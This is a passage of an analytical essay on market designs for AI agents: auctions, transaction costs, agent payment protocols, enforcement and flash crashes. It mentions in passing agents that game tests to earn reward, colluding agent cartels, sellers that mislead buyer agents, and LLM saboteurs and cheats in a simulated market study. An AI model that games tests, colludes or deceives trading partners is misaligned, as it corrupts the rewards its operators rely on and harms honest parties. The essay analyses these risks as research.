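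- **Chip design:** arranging the calculations of an image-recognition network on a chip to reduce energy use multiplied by running time.
- **Data transfer:** improving a program that sends data between cloud providers, to reduce its cost. This task is called Cloudcast.

The table separates average results from the best ones where the paper gives both. In the last two rows, lower is better.

| Task | Economy of Minds, mean | Economy of Minds, best | Comparison |
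|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | One unrestricted agent: 51.9% |
| Finance | 52.5% | 65.0% | One unrestricted agent: 45.0%; debating agents: 50.0% |
| Science | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA, a group of agents that share experience: mean 1.8%, best 5.0% |
| Chip design | 39.3 | – | One unrestricted agent: 43.1; DOSA, a specialised program: 80.2 |
| Data transfer | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve, a program that evolves code: 930 |

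The mathematics result looks much weaker as an average. The paper emphasises that the group improved from 15.9% to 57.0% and overtook the unrestricted agent, a single agent that could write a full answer. But 57.0% was the best run. The mean was 43.9%, eight points below the unrestricted agent. The economy made up for much of the restriction the researchers had imposed, but on average, lifting the restriction would have helped more.

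The finance and science tests had only 20 tasks each, so one task is worth five points. On finance, the mean lead over a single agent is one and a half tasks, and the lead over GEA, which also scored 50.0% there, is half a task. The science figures compare several stages of training, and choosing the best stage after seeing the test scores makes any method look better. The chip result is about 9% better than a single agent using the same model.

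The economy beats OpenEvolve on Cloudcast whether its best cost was 657 or 673, but the paper is inconsistent about which it was. In one passage, 673 is the average cost of three attempts, the best of which reached 657, and in another it is the best cost. The log of one run supports the first description, since that run cut the starting cost of $1,035 by 36.5%, to $657. However, the paper's claim that the economy's best cost is 28% lower than OpenEvolve's fits 673, since 657 would be 29% lower.

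Payments sometimes changed how the agents worked together. In the science run, descendants of a single "executer" agent handled nine of the eleven successful training tasks. Their prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. An early physics problem took ten steps to solve, including several checks of the calculations by a separate agent. A later protein purification problem took three: a plan, a calculation and an answer. The checking agents were still available but opted out. However, the two tasks were different, and another late task took ten steps.

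The researchers also wondered whether an agent with access to every tool would take over the finance economy. Its copies briefly multiplied, but only one was left by the end. The agents specialised in company filings and web searches kept growing in number. The generalist's prompt had filled up with cautions for every kind of work, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise about their own tools.

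### How much of the gain comes from the auction

Qi and colleagues removed one part of the finance economy at a time to see what mattered.

| Version | Mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | – |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | −4.5 |
| Without changing rich agents' prompts | 33.5% | −19.0 |
| Without correcting failed agents' prompts | 26.0% | −26.5 |

Removing the auction lowered the score by less than one task out of 20, which could easily be due to chance. Removing either of the two ways of creating new agents lowered it far more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts after seeing what worked, which other systems can do without a market.

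The payments may still help by identifying which prompts to copy and which to correct, but none of these tests isolates their effect. An experiment could do so by dividing the final reward equally among all the agents that took part in the task and keeping everything else the same. If the results were just as good, the chain of payments would be unnecessary. In the mathematics economy, changing the size of the rent or the reward lowered the mean by two to five points, which suggests the amounts matter somewhat.

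### The cost of asking every agent

The work of running Qi and colleagues' wake-up test grows in proportion to the number of agents, which is the same problem they criticise in central planners. At each step, the agents run a language model to decide whether to act, although only one of them will. The protein purification task had 14 agents and took three steps, so it could require up to 42 tests. With 1,000 agents, the same three steps would take up to 3,000 tests.

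As with bids, running the tests in parallel saves time but not tokens. A search that takes little compute could reduce the number of tests by first picking a few likely candidates, as in *SSR*. But that would bring back a central filter, and an agent the filter left out could never show that it was useful.

Baum's agents also did some work in every auction, but they were short programs that ran quickly. They paid a tax on the computing they used, which favored brief programs. Economy of Minds charges every agent the same rent, so an agent pays no less if its wake-up test uses less computing.

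In the data-transfer comparison, the number of episodes is a poor guide to the amount of computing because it leaves out the wake-up tests. Economy of Minds needed 30 training episodes, while OpenEvolve ran for 300 rounds. Ten logged episodes averaged about eleven steps each, so 30 such episodes would have required about 1,900 wake-up tests even if only the six original agents had been present throughout. These tests are probably much shorter than a request to rewrite a program, and OpenEvolve did take longer to run.

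*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes tests that have so far used populations of only 10 to 17 agents. The researchers plan to compare a larger group of agents with a stronger model and with a single model given more time to think, all on the same computing budget. Until they do, there is no good evidence that this kind of market has low coordination overhead or that it would work with hundreds of language-model agents.

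### What people still decide

No manager assigns work to the agents in Economy of Minds, but people design much of the system, including the first prompts, the roles, the reward, and the rent. In the data-transfer task, only "finalizer" agents may bid near the end. The order of the practice problems also matters. The mathematics agents reached about 57% when they started with easy problems and 47% when they started with hard ones.

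The reward is especially important because the economy copies the agents that earn it. If a coding task pays whenever the tests pass, an agent that cheats the tests will get rich, and the system will create more agents like it. Bankruptcy removes agents that lose money, which aren't necessarily the ones that do harm. It may not remove cartels either. Payments between colluding agents cancel out within the group, so Qi and colleagues concluded that the group can survive, and even become a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders.

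### One agent at a time

The Hayek machine and Economy of Minds both let only one agent act at each step. This avoids disputes over who earned the reward, but it prevents agents from working on different parts of a task at once. Even if the population chooses well which agent acts next, it might finish no sooner than a single agent doing the same steps.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, proposed a way around this limit. They point out that in existing systems each winner buys the whole state of the world and must value all of it. They would divide the world into separate goods, so that many agents could buy, change and sell different parts at the same time. In a software project, one agent might own the payment code while another owned the search page, and each would need to value only its own part.

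The market would then need prices for many goods, including goods that are worth more together than apart. Computing such prices is often intractable, and the proposal assumes that some procedure can do it. The proposal also has to divide the world so that each agent's actions affect only what it owns. That would be difficult in software, where a change to the payment code can break the search page.

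## The costs of finding partners, making deals and paying

In the Hayek machine and Economy of Minds, one program runs every auction and transfers the money, so agents don't have to find buyers or collect payments. Agents that belong to different companies have to arrange all this themselves. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of using a market, including those of finding a partner, agreeing on terms, paying, and checking that both sides kept the deal.

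### Why firms exist

Although prices can coordinate production, much of it takes place inside firms, where managers give orders. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that a worker who moves to another department usually does so because a manager ordered it, whatever the relative prices are. He explained this by the cost of using prices. Somebody has to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

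Hiring an employee is especially useful when a buyer can't yet say what it will need. A software company can buy a single security check on the market because both sides can describe the job. It would struggle to write a contract for whatever help its programmers turn out to need next month, so it hires someone and decides later what that person will do.

Coase also had to explain why one giant firm doesn't run everything. As a firm takes on more work, organising each additional transaction tends to cost more, and managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991), he recalled being puzzled as a student that many Western economists thought Lenin could not run Russia as one big factory, even though some factories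 in their own countries were extremely large.

The same comparison applies to a developer's lead agent. Suppose the lead agent spends 0.5 cents on tokens to assign one more task, while announcing the task on a market, collecting bids and paying the winner costs 0.8 cents. If both methods choose equally good workers, the lead agent should assign the task. In a larger population, the lead agent has more reports to read, so its cost per task might rise to 1 cent. The market would then be cheaper.

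### What AI agents could change

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs. Software may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once, and it can keep haggling for months because it costs little to run. Companies might then buy services that they now produce themselves.

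Agents could also make some market designs practical. Deferred acceptance, the matching procedure that some cities use to assign school places, requires participants to rank their options. Few people would rank thousands of jobs, but an agent could do it from a description of what its user wants.

However, Coase's argument compares the cost of using the market with the cost of managing a firm, and AI may lower both. A lead agent that can read a thousand reports cheaply makes a large firm easier to manage, so firms could grow instead of shrinking if management costs fall faster than market costs.

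Shahidi and colleagues also describe several ways cheap transactions could make markets worse. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, applicants send out far more applications, and employers have to spend more on screening them. An agent that sells security checks could face the same problem if a thousand buyers' agents ask it for quotes they will probably decline. One remedy is to charge for each request. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI programs for each page they collect.

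If agents make buyers better at shopping, sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers largely persisted despite the internet, which many economists had expected to eliminate them. An agent can also search efficiently for the wrong thing if its user can't fully describe what they want. A house seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of features and be unable to list them all.

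Large platforms have reasons to keep transaction costs high. Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that agents talking in ordinary language could reduce the cost of communication between businesses and customers to almost nothing. A platform can preserve that cost, and much of its market power, by stopping outside agents from communicating with the businesses on it.

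### Searching for a seller

Suppose an agent repairing a company's payment code wants to buy a security check from another company's agent. Sellers' prices are spread evenly between 1 and 2 cents. If the agent collects n quotes, the lowest will on average be

1 + 1/(n + 1) cents

If sellers' prices for a small job are spread evenly between 1 and 2 cents, the lowest price averages 1.5 cents with one quote, 1.33 with two and 1.25 with three. If a quote takes 500 tokens to read and a million tokens cost $2, reading each quote costs 0.1 cents. The second quote is worth reading because it saves 0.17 cents on average, but the third isn't because it saves only 0.08 cents. For a job priced between $1 and $2, 31 quotes are worth reading. Agents that cost little to run can search much more widely than people, but they should still stop early on very small purchases.

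In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested how well language-model agents search and buy. They simulated markets with up to 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent could search the listings, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay.

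The researchers measured the customer's benefit as

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, its value is $20, so buying it for $9 from a restaurant that offers everything the customer asked for gives a benefit of $11. Buying it for $8 from a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for gives a loss of $8, because a fit of 0 reduces the meal's value to zero.

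In the easiest condition, called perfect search, each agent received the three businesses that best matched its request. Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came very close to the highest total benefit possible, but the search system had already done most of the sorting. In a more realistic condition, agents wrote their own queries and received pages of ten businesses, selected by the items they sold. Benefits fell, although the commercial models still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items, regardless of extra features.

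When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses did not generally make better purchases. The researchers suspect that long lists led agents into conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose offers arrived before better ones.

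### Choosing an offer and agreeing terms

When three businesses made offers, agents accepted the first one in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The gap was smaller in some cases, such as when GPT-4.1 bought from contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5.

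Taking the first offer is sometimes reasonable, since waiting for another quote can cost more than it saves, and it does no harm when later offers are no better. But if buyers do it regardless of price, a seller can overcharge without losing customers, as long as it answers quickly. Prices then no longer do what Hayek wanted them to do, which is to steer buyers away from scarce services. Sellers would also gain more from faster servers than from better work.

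A market could reduce this advantage by holding all offers for two seconds and then showing them together in random order, much like a sealed-bid auction. Some evidence suggests this would help. When the same researchers listed three identical businesses in a search result, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors, so a buyer using it would also have to correct for this bias. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at waiting and comparing.

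Some businesses in the experiment tried to mislead the customers' agents. The stronger models mostly resisted, while several weaker ones sent these businesses a much larger share of their payments. An agent that buys from strangers therefore needs either a capable model or an independent way to check sellers' claims, and both cost money.

Standard terms can remove most of the negotiation. Coase observed in his lecture that stock exchanges, which economists often cite as nearly perfect markets, regulate in detail what members can trade, when they can trade it and how they settle trades. He thought that fast trading would be impossible without such rules. Agents could trade a standard security check, such as one that covers up to 10,000 lines of code and finishes within one minute, and negotiate only the price. Someone would have to write the standard and revise it when it stopped suiting the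 work.

### Paying inside a web request

The crypto company Coinbase introduced the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. It makes payment part of an ordinary web request and takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that had long existed on the web but was hardly in use. If the security check costs 2 cents, the purchase works as follows:

1. The repair agent sends a request for the check to the seller's server.
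2. The server replies with code 402, the price, and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for 2 cents and sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. A company called a facilitator verifies the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, a public record of transactions kept by many computers. The facilitator also pays the blockchain's fee.
5. The server returns the result of the check.

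The money is nearly always USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. A developer puts some in the agent's wallet, and the agent can then spend it without a person approving each purchase.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes three other protocols that deal with related problems. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that users can buy things within a conversation. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, supports payments between machines for services such as data access and the use of AI models.

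Small purchases are the main argument for a system like x402. In *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports that the company Chainalysis analyzed payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped create, and found that more than 87% were for less than 10 cents. For payments that small, the card fee can exceed the price of the service.

Blockchain fees are lower, but they still matter for the smallest purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fees on Base are about 0.26 cents a payment. That adds 13% to the cost of a 2-cent security check, whoever pays it, and would be more than twice the price of a 0.1-cent data lookup. Rothschild expects machines to trade many goods worth less than a cent, and those trades would need a cheaper payment method.

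Some x402 sellers already let buyers combine purchases. An agent could pay $1 for a thousand lookups at once, which would spread one transaction fee across all of them. But this makes enforcement more important, because either the buyer has to trust the seller to deliver all thousand, or the seller has to deliver first and trust the buyer to pay.

### Who is paying whom

According to the Chainalysis figures, the total number of x402 payments on Base grew from about 1,500 by the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million just over a year later. In many of these payments, nobody bought anything from anyone else, so the total alone does not show that there is a large economy of AI agents.

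Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. They traced where the money came from and where it went, and used this to group wallets, mainly by finding payers with the same source of funds.

| What the payment records show | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
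| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient were in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the researchers found no such link | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets accounted for most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. The 337 wallets in the largest internal group made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. That recipient sent 98% of the $415,765 it received back to the wallet that had funded the group.

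Internal payments may be genuine, since a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might move money between them while providing a real service. The estimate of genuine trade between independent parties is therefore very wide, from $0.19 million to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments to services in the main public catalogue from payers with no detected link to them. It could be too low, because it omits sellers outside the catalogue. The upper figure counts every payment that was not provably fictitious, and it falls to $12.8 million if internal payments are left out.

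Inflating the number of payments is cheap because facilitators usually pay the blockchain fees. It can also move a service up public rankings, which are ordered by number of payments. The 31.6 million payments to one recipient cost their operator less than $7,000 in money it didn't get back. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, the number of payments fell sharply. Several of the large groups were winding down at about the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

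The catalogue shows how hard search can be outside a simulation. It listed 25,163 services on Base, but these led to only 811 different recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 52% replied with a request for payment, so an agent that picked a host at random would have failed to get a price almost half the time.

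Most payments also ran one way, from many wallets to one recipient, and the main recipients shared hardly any payers. Ordinary shops have many customers too, so this pattern doesn't prove that the trade was fake. But if agents bought services, added some work and sold the result, as Miller and Drexler imagined in 1988, there should be chains of payments from one agent to the next, and Ling and colleagues found very few.

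### Why a blockchain can't identify an AI agent

A blockchain records the paying address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. A valid signature proves that the signer had the key to the wallet. An AI agent that compared five sellers before choosing one produces the same kind of record as a five-line script that buys the same weather report every hour. Owners can declare in public registries that an address belongs to an agent, but registration is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims, and most owners don't register.

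Hodge, writing for the analytics company TRM Labs, estimated a range. He started with $52.7 million in x402 payments across three blockchains since May 2025. After he removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, $25.6 million of likely commerce remained.

His looser test counted payers as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. It put the agents' share at 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer either be in a public registry or have paid more than one seller. It put the share at 0.6%, or about $150,000.

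Both tests assume that an agent buys different things at different prices. A single-purpose agent that pays the same seller the same amount every time would count as a script, so the true share could be above 7.5%. It could also be lower, since an ordinary program can easily make varied payments to several sellers.

Ling and colleagues also measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, where 0 means a constant rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for payers of services in the public catalogue that belonged to no linked group, and 0.12 for payers in internal groups. A strong daily rhythm suggests that people's needs drive the payments, but it doesn't show whether an AI agent chose the seller. An agent working through the night on a long project would have a flat pattern, as a script would.

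### Making sure both sides deliver

Once the repair agent has paid its 2 cents, the seller could keep the money and send nothing useful. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several ways of dealing with cheating in a simulated market. The 18 agents all ran on the model DeepSeek-V3, were instructed to maximise their own points, and had no obligations to one another.

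The market had three goods. Each agent could produce one of them and lost 1 point for each unit it made. It earned 3 points for each unit of the other two goods that it consumed. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each good it needed gained 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 points. The market had no money, and an agent that received an offer could take the other agent's goods without handing over its own.

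Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules, all of which let agents talk to one another. After round 50, they added four programs that always cheated. They added four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, which made almost half the traders cheats. The table gives the average total for the honest agents.

| Rule | How it works | Points | Compared with talk alone |
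|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program can carry out the trade for both sides | 1,556 | +29% |
| Changing partners | Agents see reputation scores and can drop cheats | 1,352 | +12% |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines or suspends agents that misbehave | 1,288 | +7% |
| Talk alone | Agents can only warn one another | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts | Both sides sign, and breaking the deal costs 6 points | 1,130 | −7% |
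| Reputation scores | Everyone sees each agent's record | 1,105 | −9% |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to have a case judged | 852 | −30% |
| Private punishment | An agent can pay 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 | −43% |

Mediation was free, took a single step and prevented cheating instead of punishing it afterwards. If both sides handed a trade to the mediator, neither could keep the other's goods without giving up its own. Contracts took several steps to propose, review and sign, and agents often declined them. The market with contracts completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when agents could only talk, and agents still broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of private punishment to agents leaving others to bear the cost of punishing.

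Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a later experiment, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents that had basic instructions to sabotage the market, and the honest agents' total rose by 14%. The researchers think the saboteurs accidentally provided more trading opportunities, but the rise could also be random variation, which suggests how large such variation could be. Mediation's lead is more convincing because it grew as cheats arrived, from 13% over talk alone in the first 50 rounds to 44% in the last 50.

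More capable saboteurs reduced the total under mediation by at most 13%. Honest agents still earned more than they had under talk alone against the simple cheats. Ng and Shen didn't test the other rules against these saboteurs.

The market without formal rules also held up fairly well. Honest agents' points fell by only 11% between the first and last 50 rounds. They could see each partner's past behavior, which probably helped them avoid the cheats. The experiment therefore doesn't support the common assumption that self-interested agents stop trading unless someone enforces their deals.

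A real mediator would have a harder job than the simulated one, because the simulation could always tell whether goods had changed hands. For the security check, a mediator could hold the payment until a report arrived, but it would then have to judge the report's quality. Automatic tests can settle this for some work. Otherwise the mediator may have to repeat much of the check, which could cost more than the 2 cents at stake. Before trading began in the experiment's most successful market, the agents collectively chose the simulated mediator's rules by vote.

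x402 puts the payment on a public record, but the record doesn't show whether the seller delivered. The buyer's simplest remedy is to go elsewhere next time. If a seller makes a profit of 0.5 cents on each check and expects 200 more orders from the same buyer, cheating once gains it at most 2 cents and puts $1 of future profit at risk. This works only if buyers can recognise the seller again. A cheat that can open a new wallet under another name loses very little.

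A market could require a deposit from each new seller, perhaps $5, and keep it if the seller cheats. Deposits would discourage disposable identities, but they would also keep out some honest newcomers, and someone would have to rule on disputes. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identities that tie agents to a verified person or company, which would make it easier to permanently ban a cheat. These systems need wide adoption to work.

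If a faulty security check lets thieves into the company's payment system, the loss could be thousands of times the price of the check. Shahidi and colleagues note that people still disagree about who should be liable, the user who delegated the decision or the firm that built or deployed the agent. A cautious company might let its agents spend a few cents freely and require a person to approve any purchase that could do serious damage. Those purchases would then have to wait for the person's review, however quickly the agents found each other and agreed on a price.

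## Fast trading, delays and crashes

Agents that trade without waiting for a person's approval can respond to a shortage in seconds, but their market can also go wrong before anyone notices. Trouble often starts when many traders act on old information, or when they all respond to new information in the same way.

### When replies arrive a round late

In the earlier example with failed chips, agents want 12/p GPU-hours at a price of p, supply has fallen to 8, and the auctioneer changes the price each round by k times the shortage. With prompt replies, the price settles as long as k is below 0.375. Suppose instead that replies arrive one round late:

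p(t+1) = p(t) + k(12/p(t−1) − 8)

The auctioneer now keeps raising the price for a round after demand has fallen far enough. Near the clearing price of 1.5, a small error e changes according to

e(t+1) = e(t) − 5.33k · e(t−1)

The error shrinks to zero only if 5.33k is less than 1, so k must be below 0.1875. A delay of one round halves the largest stable step.

| Round | Prompt replies, k = 0.1875 | Late replies, k = 0.1875 | Late replies, k = 0.1 |
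|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 1.45 |

A step of 0.1875 worked best when replies were prompt, but when replies are late, the price keeps swinging between about 1 and more than 2. With a step of 0.1 the price settles, but it takes twelve rounds to stay within 1% of the clearing price, compared with four when replies were prompt.

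An auctioneer that knows about the delay can fix this by setting k = 0.047. The price then comes within 1% after four rounds, only one more than the best step needs when replies arrive without delay.

An auctioneer can also create a delay by changing the price faster than agents can answer. Suppose agents need two seconds to reply and the price changes every fifth of a second. Each reply is then nine rounds late, and k must stay below 0.031. Even with a well-chosen step, the price takes 23 rounds, or 4.6 seconds, to come within 1%. If the auctioneer waited for the replies, the price would take three rounds of two seconds, or six seconds in total. The faster schedule saves little time and takes almost eight times as many messages.

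### Crowds that follow old information

Delays can cause similar trouble without an auctioneer. Huberman and Hogg (1988), in *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies*, studied programs that choose between shared resources using imperfect and outdated information. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* (1995), set out the model for two resources. If f is the share of agents using the first one, then

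df/dt = α(ρ − f)

Here α is how often agents reconsider their choice, and ρ is the probability that an agent that reconsiders picks the first resource. ρ depends on each resource's apparent payoff some time ago.

In Youssefmir and Huberman's numerical example, agents choose between two resources, which both give a payoff of 6.25 when 75% of the agents use the first. When only half use the first, it gives 6.17 and the second gives 5.5, so agents should move to the first. When 90% use the first, it gives 5.98 and the second gives 6.7, so some should leave. Agents working from old figures keep moving to the first resource after it has become crowded, and then too many of them leave. With a long enough delay, the share of agents using each resource swings back and forth or becomes chaotic, which lowers the agents' payoffs. Uncertainty about payoffs has a milder effect, moving the population towards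 an even split.

Diversity among the agents can stabilize the system. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman let agents switch between strategies and made the successful strategies spread. Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate this with 100 strategies that use information between 5 and 45 time units old. Each agent reconsiders about once per time unit. At the start, 99% of the agents used the freshest information, and the system was chaotic. The system settled down as the agents spread out over the other strategies. Agents that use information of different ages don't all move at once, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

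In simulations with 5,000 agents, however, Youssefmir and Huberman saw sudden bursts of instability interrupt the calm. Many mixes of strategies were stable, so the population drifted at random from one mix to another and occasionally reached an unstable one. When agents switched strategies more often, the system recovered faster from each burst but had more of them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

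The best-known failure of a fast market began with futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contract, known as the E-mini, trades only electronically and was worth roughly $50,000 at the time. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the sequence of events from the official report by two US regulators. The table combines that sequence with details from the exchange's owner and the trade press.

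| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | The price is down 5.1%, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at 1 cent |
| 2:51 | The selling program stops |
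| 3:08 | The futures price is almost back to its earlier level |

The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, so the program's trading target rose in proportion. High volume normally suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes the report's lesson that it is not a reliable sign of this in a volatile market.

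By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, less than 1% of the number that morning. According to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. This drop was roughly a fifth of the whole fall.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. But the firms and the slower professional market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. In a 2014 version of the paper, the researchers argue that the fast traders made the fall worse by taking the last few contracts on offer at each price ahead of slower traders.

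Outdated information also played a part. ForexLive (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes. Some of the traders who depended on these quotes were, like Huberman and Hogg's agents, acting on outdated information.

### Pausing the market

The five-second pause is the main evidence that trading halts work. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price. CME Group told regulators that the futures stopped falling when the pause began. The selling program was still running when trading resumed, so the recovery didn't depend on the seller stopping. But this is a single case, and the price might have recovered without the pause.

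Halting or slowing trading on one exchange may not stop a fall in prices if the same shares trade elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling stocks, including Accenture's, but according to CME Group, orders moved to other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers, and the prices kept falling. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. A market for AI agents would need to halt trading in a good everywhere it is sold, which is easy on one company's cluster but hard among many independent sellers.

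A five-second halt was long enough for trading programs in 2010. In that time, an agent that needs two seconds for each call to a language model could read the news and revise one bid, but it couldn't investigate much. A halt of half a minute might suit such agents better, although agents with urgent jobs would have to wait. The operator of a computing cluster could let agents keep the hours they already hold during the halt, so that running jobs continue.

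Exchanges can also limit how far a price may move. If a cluster's price can rise by at most 10% a round, it needs five rounds to get from 1 to 1.5. The limit slows a rise caused by failed chips as much as one caused by a false alarm. When chips really have failed, agents want more hours than the cluster has until the price rises enough, and the operator has to ration the hours another way.

### Spikes and races too fast for people

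Smaller crashes may be over before anyone can respond. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson and colleagues looked for crashes and spikes lasting less than 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo reports that they found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. In each, a stock's price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. Crashes shorter than 0.65 seconds and spikes shorter than 0.95 seconds were especially frequent. Johnson and colleagues concluded that only machines were taking part in the market at these speeds.

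It's less clear that the trading programs were triggering one another's trades. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60% of the events they studied, most of the price change came from a single order. If one large order uses up all the offers near the current price, splitting the order or setting a worst acceptable price would help, and neither requires halting trading for everyone else.

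Fast traders also race one another. Suppose a seller offers a GPU-hour at 5 credits, and news arrives that makes it worth 6. The seller tries to cancel the offer while buyers try to accept it, and whoever's message arrives first gains the 1-credit difference. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured such races on the London Stock Exchange. It used 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out.

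For each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, trading firms raced each other about once a minute. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Sellers who expect to lose some races have to charge everyone a little more.

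A frequent batch auction removes most of the reward for speed. The exchange collects orders for a short period, then clears them all at one price, as in a sealed-bid auction. If it does this once a second, a trader that is 10 millionths of a second faster gains an advantage only if news arrives during one particular 10 millionths of a second near the end of the period, a chance of 1 in 100,000. Otherwise the traders have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, though they calculated this from their data and didn't run a trial of batch auctions.

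With one-second batches, orders wait half a second on average, which hardly matters to an agent that takes two seconds to think. But batches that short wouldn't prevent races among such agents. If one agent responds to news in two seconds and another in four, the operator would need one-minute batches to limit the faster agent's advantage to 1 piece of news in 30, and orders would wait 30 seconds on average. That might be acceptable for buying tomorrow's computing time, but not for a task that takes ten seconds.

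### What changes when agents take seconds to think

Language-model agents are far too slow to compete in races measured in millionths of a second. If they trade directly, people could also have time to notice that a price is falling, though probably not to understand why. This protection disappears if the agents leave their bidding to small programs. The program that sold 75,000 contracts followed its instructions exactly, but they set no minimum price. An agent that leaves a bidding program unattended should at least set such a limit.

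Delay causes the same problem in fast and slow markets, because stability depends on how old the information is relative to the time between price changes. A market that reprices every 10 seconds using demand data that is 20 seconds old has the same difficulty as one that reprices every 10 microseconds using data that is 20 microseconds old.

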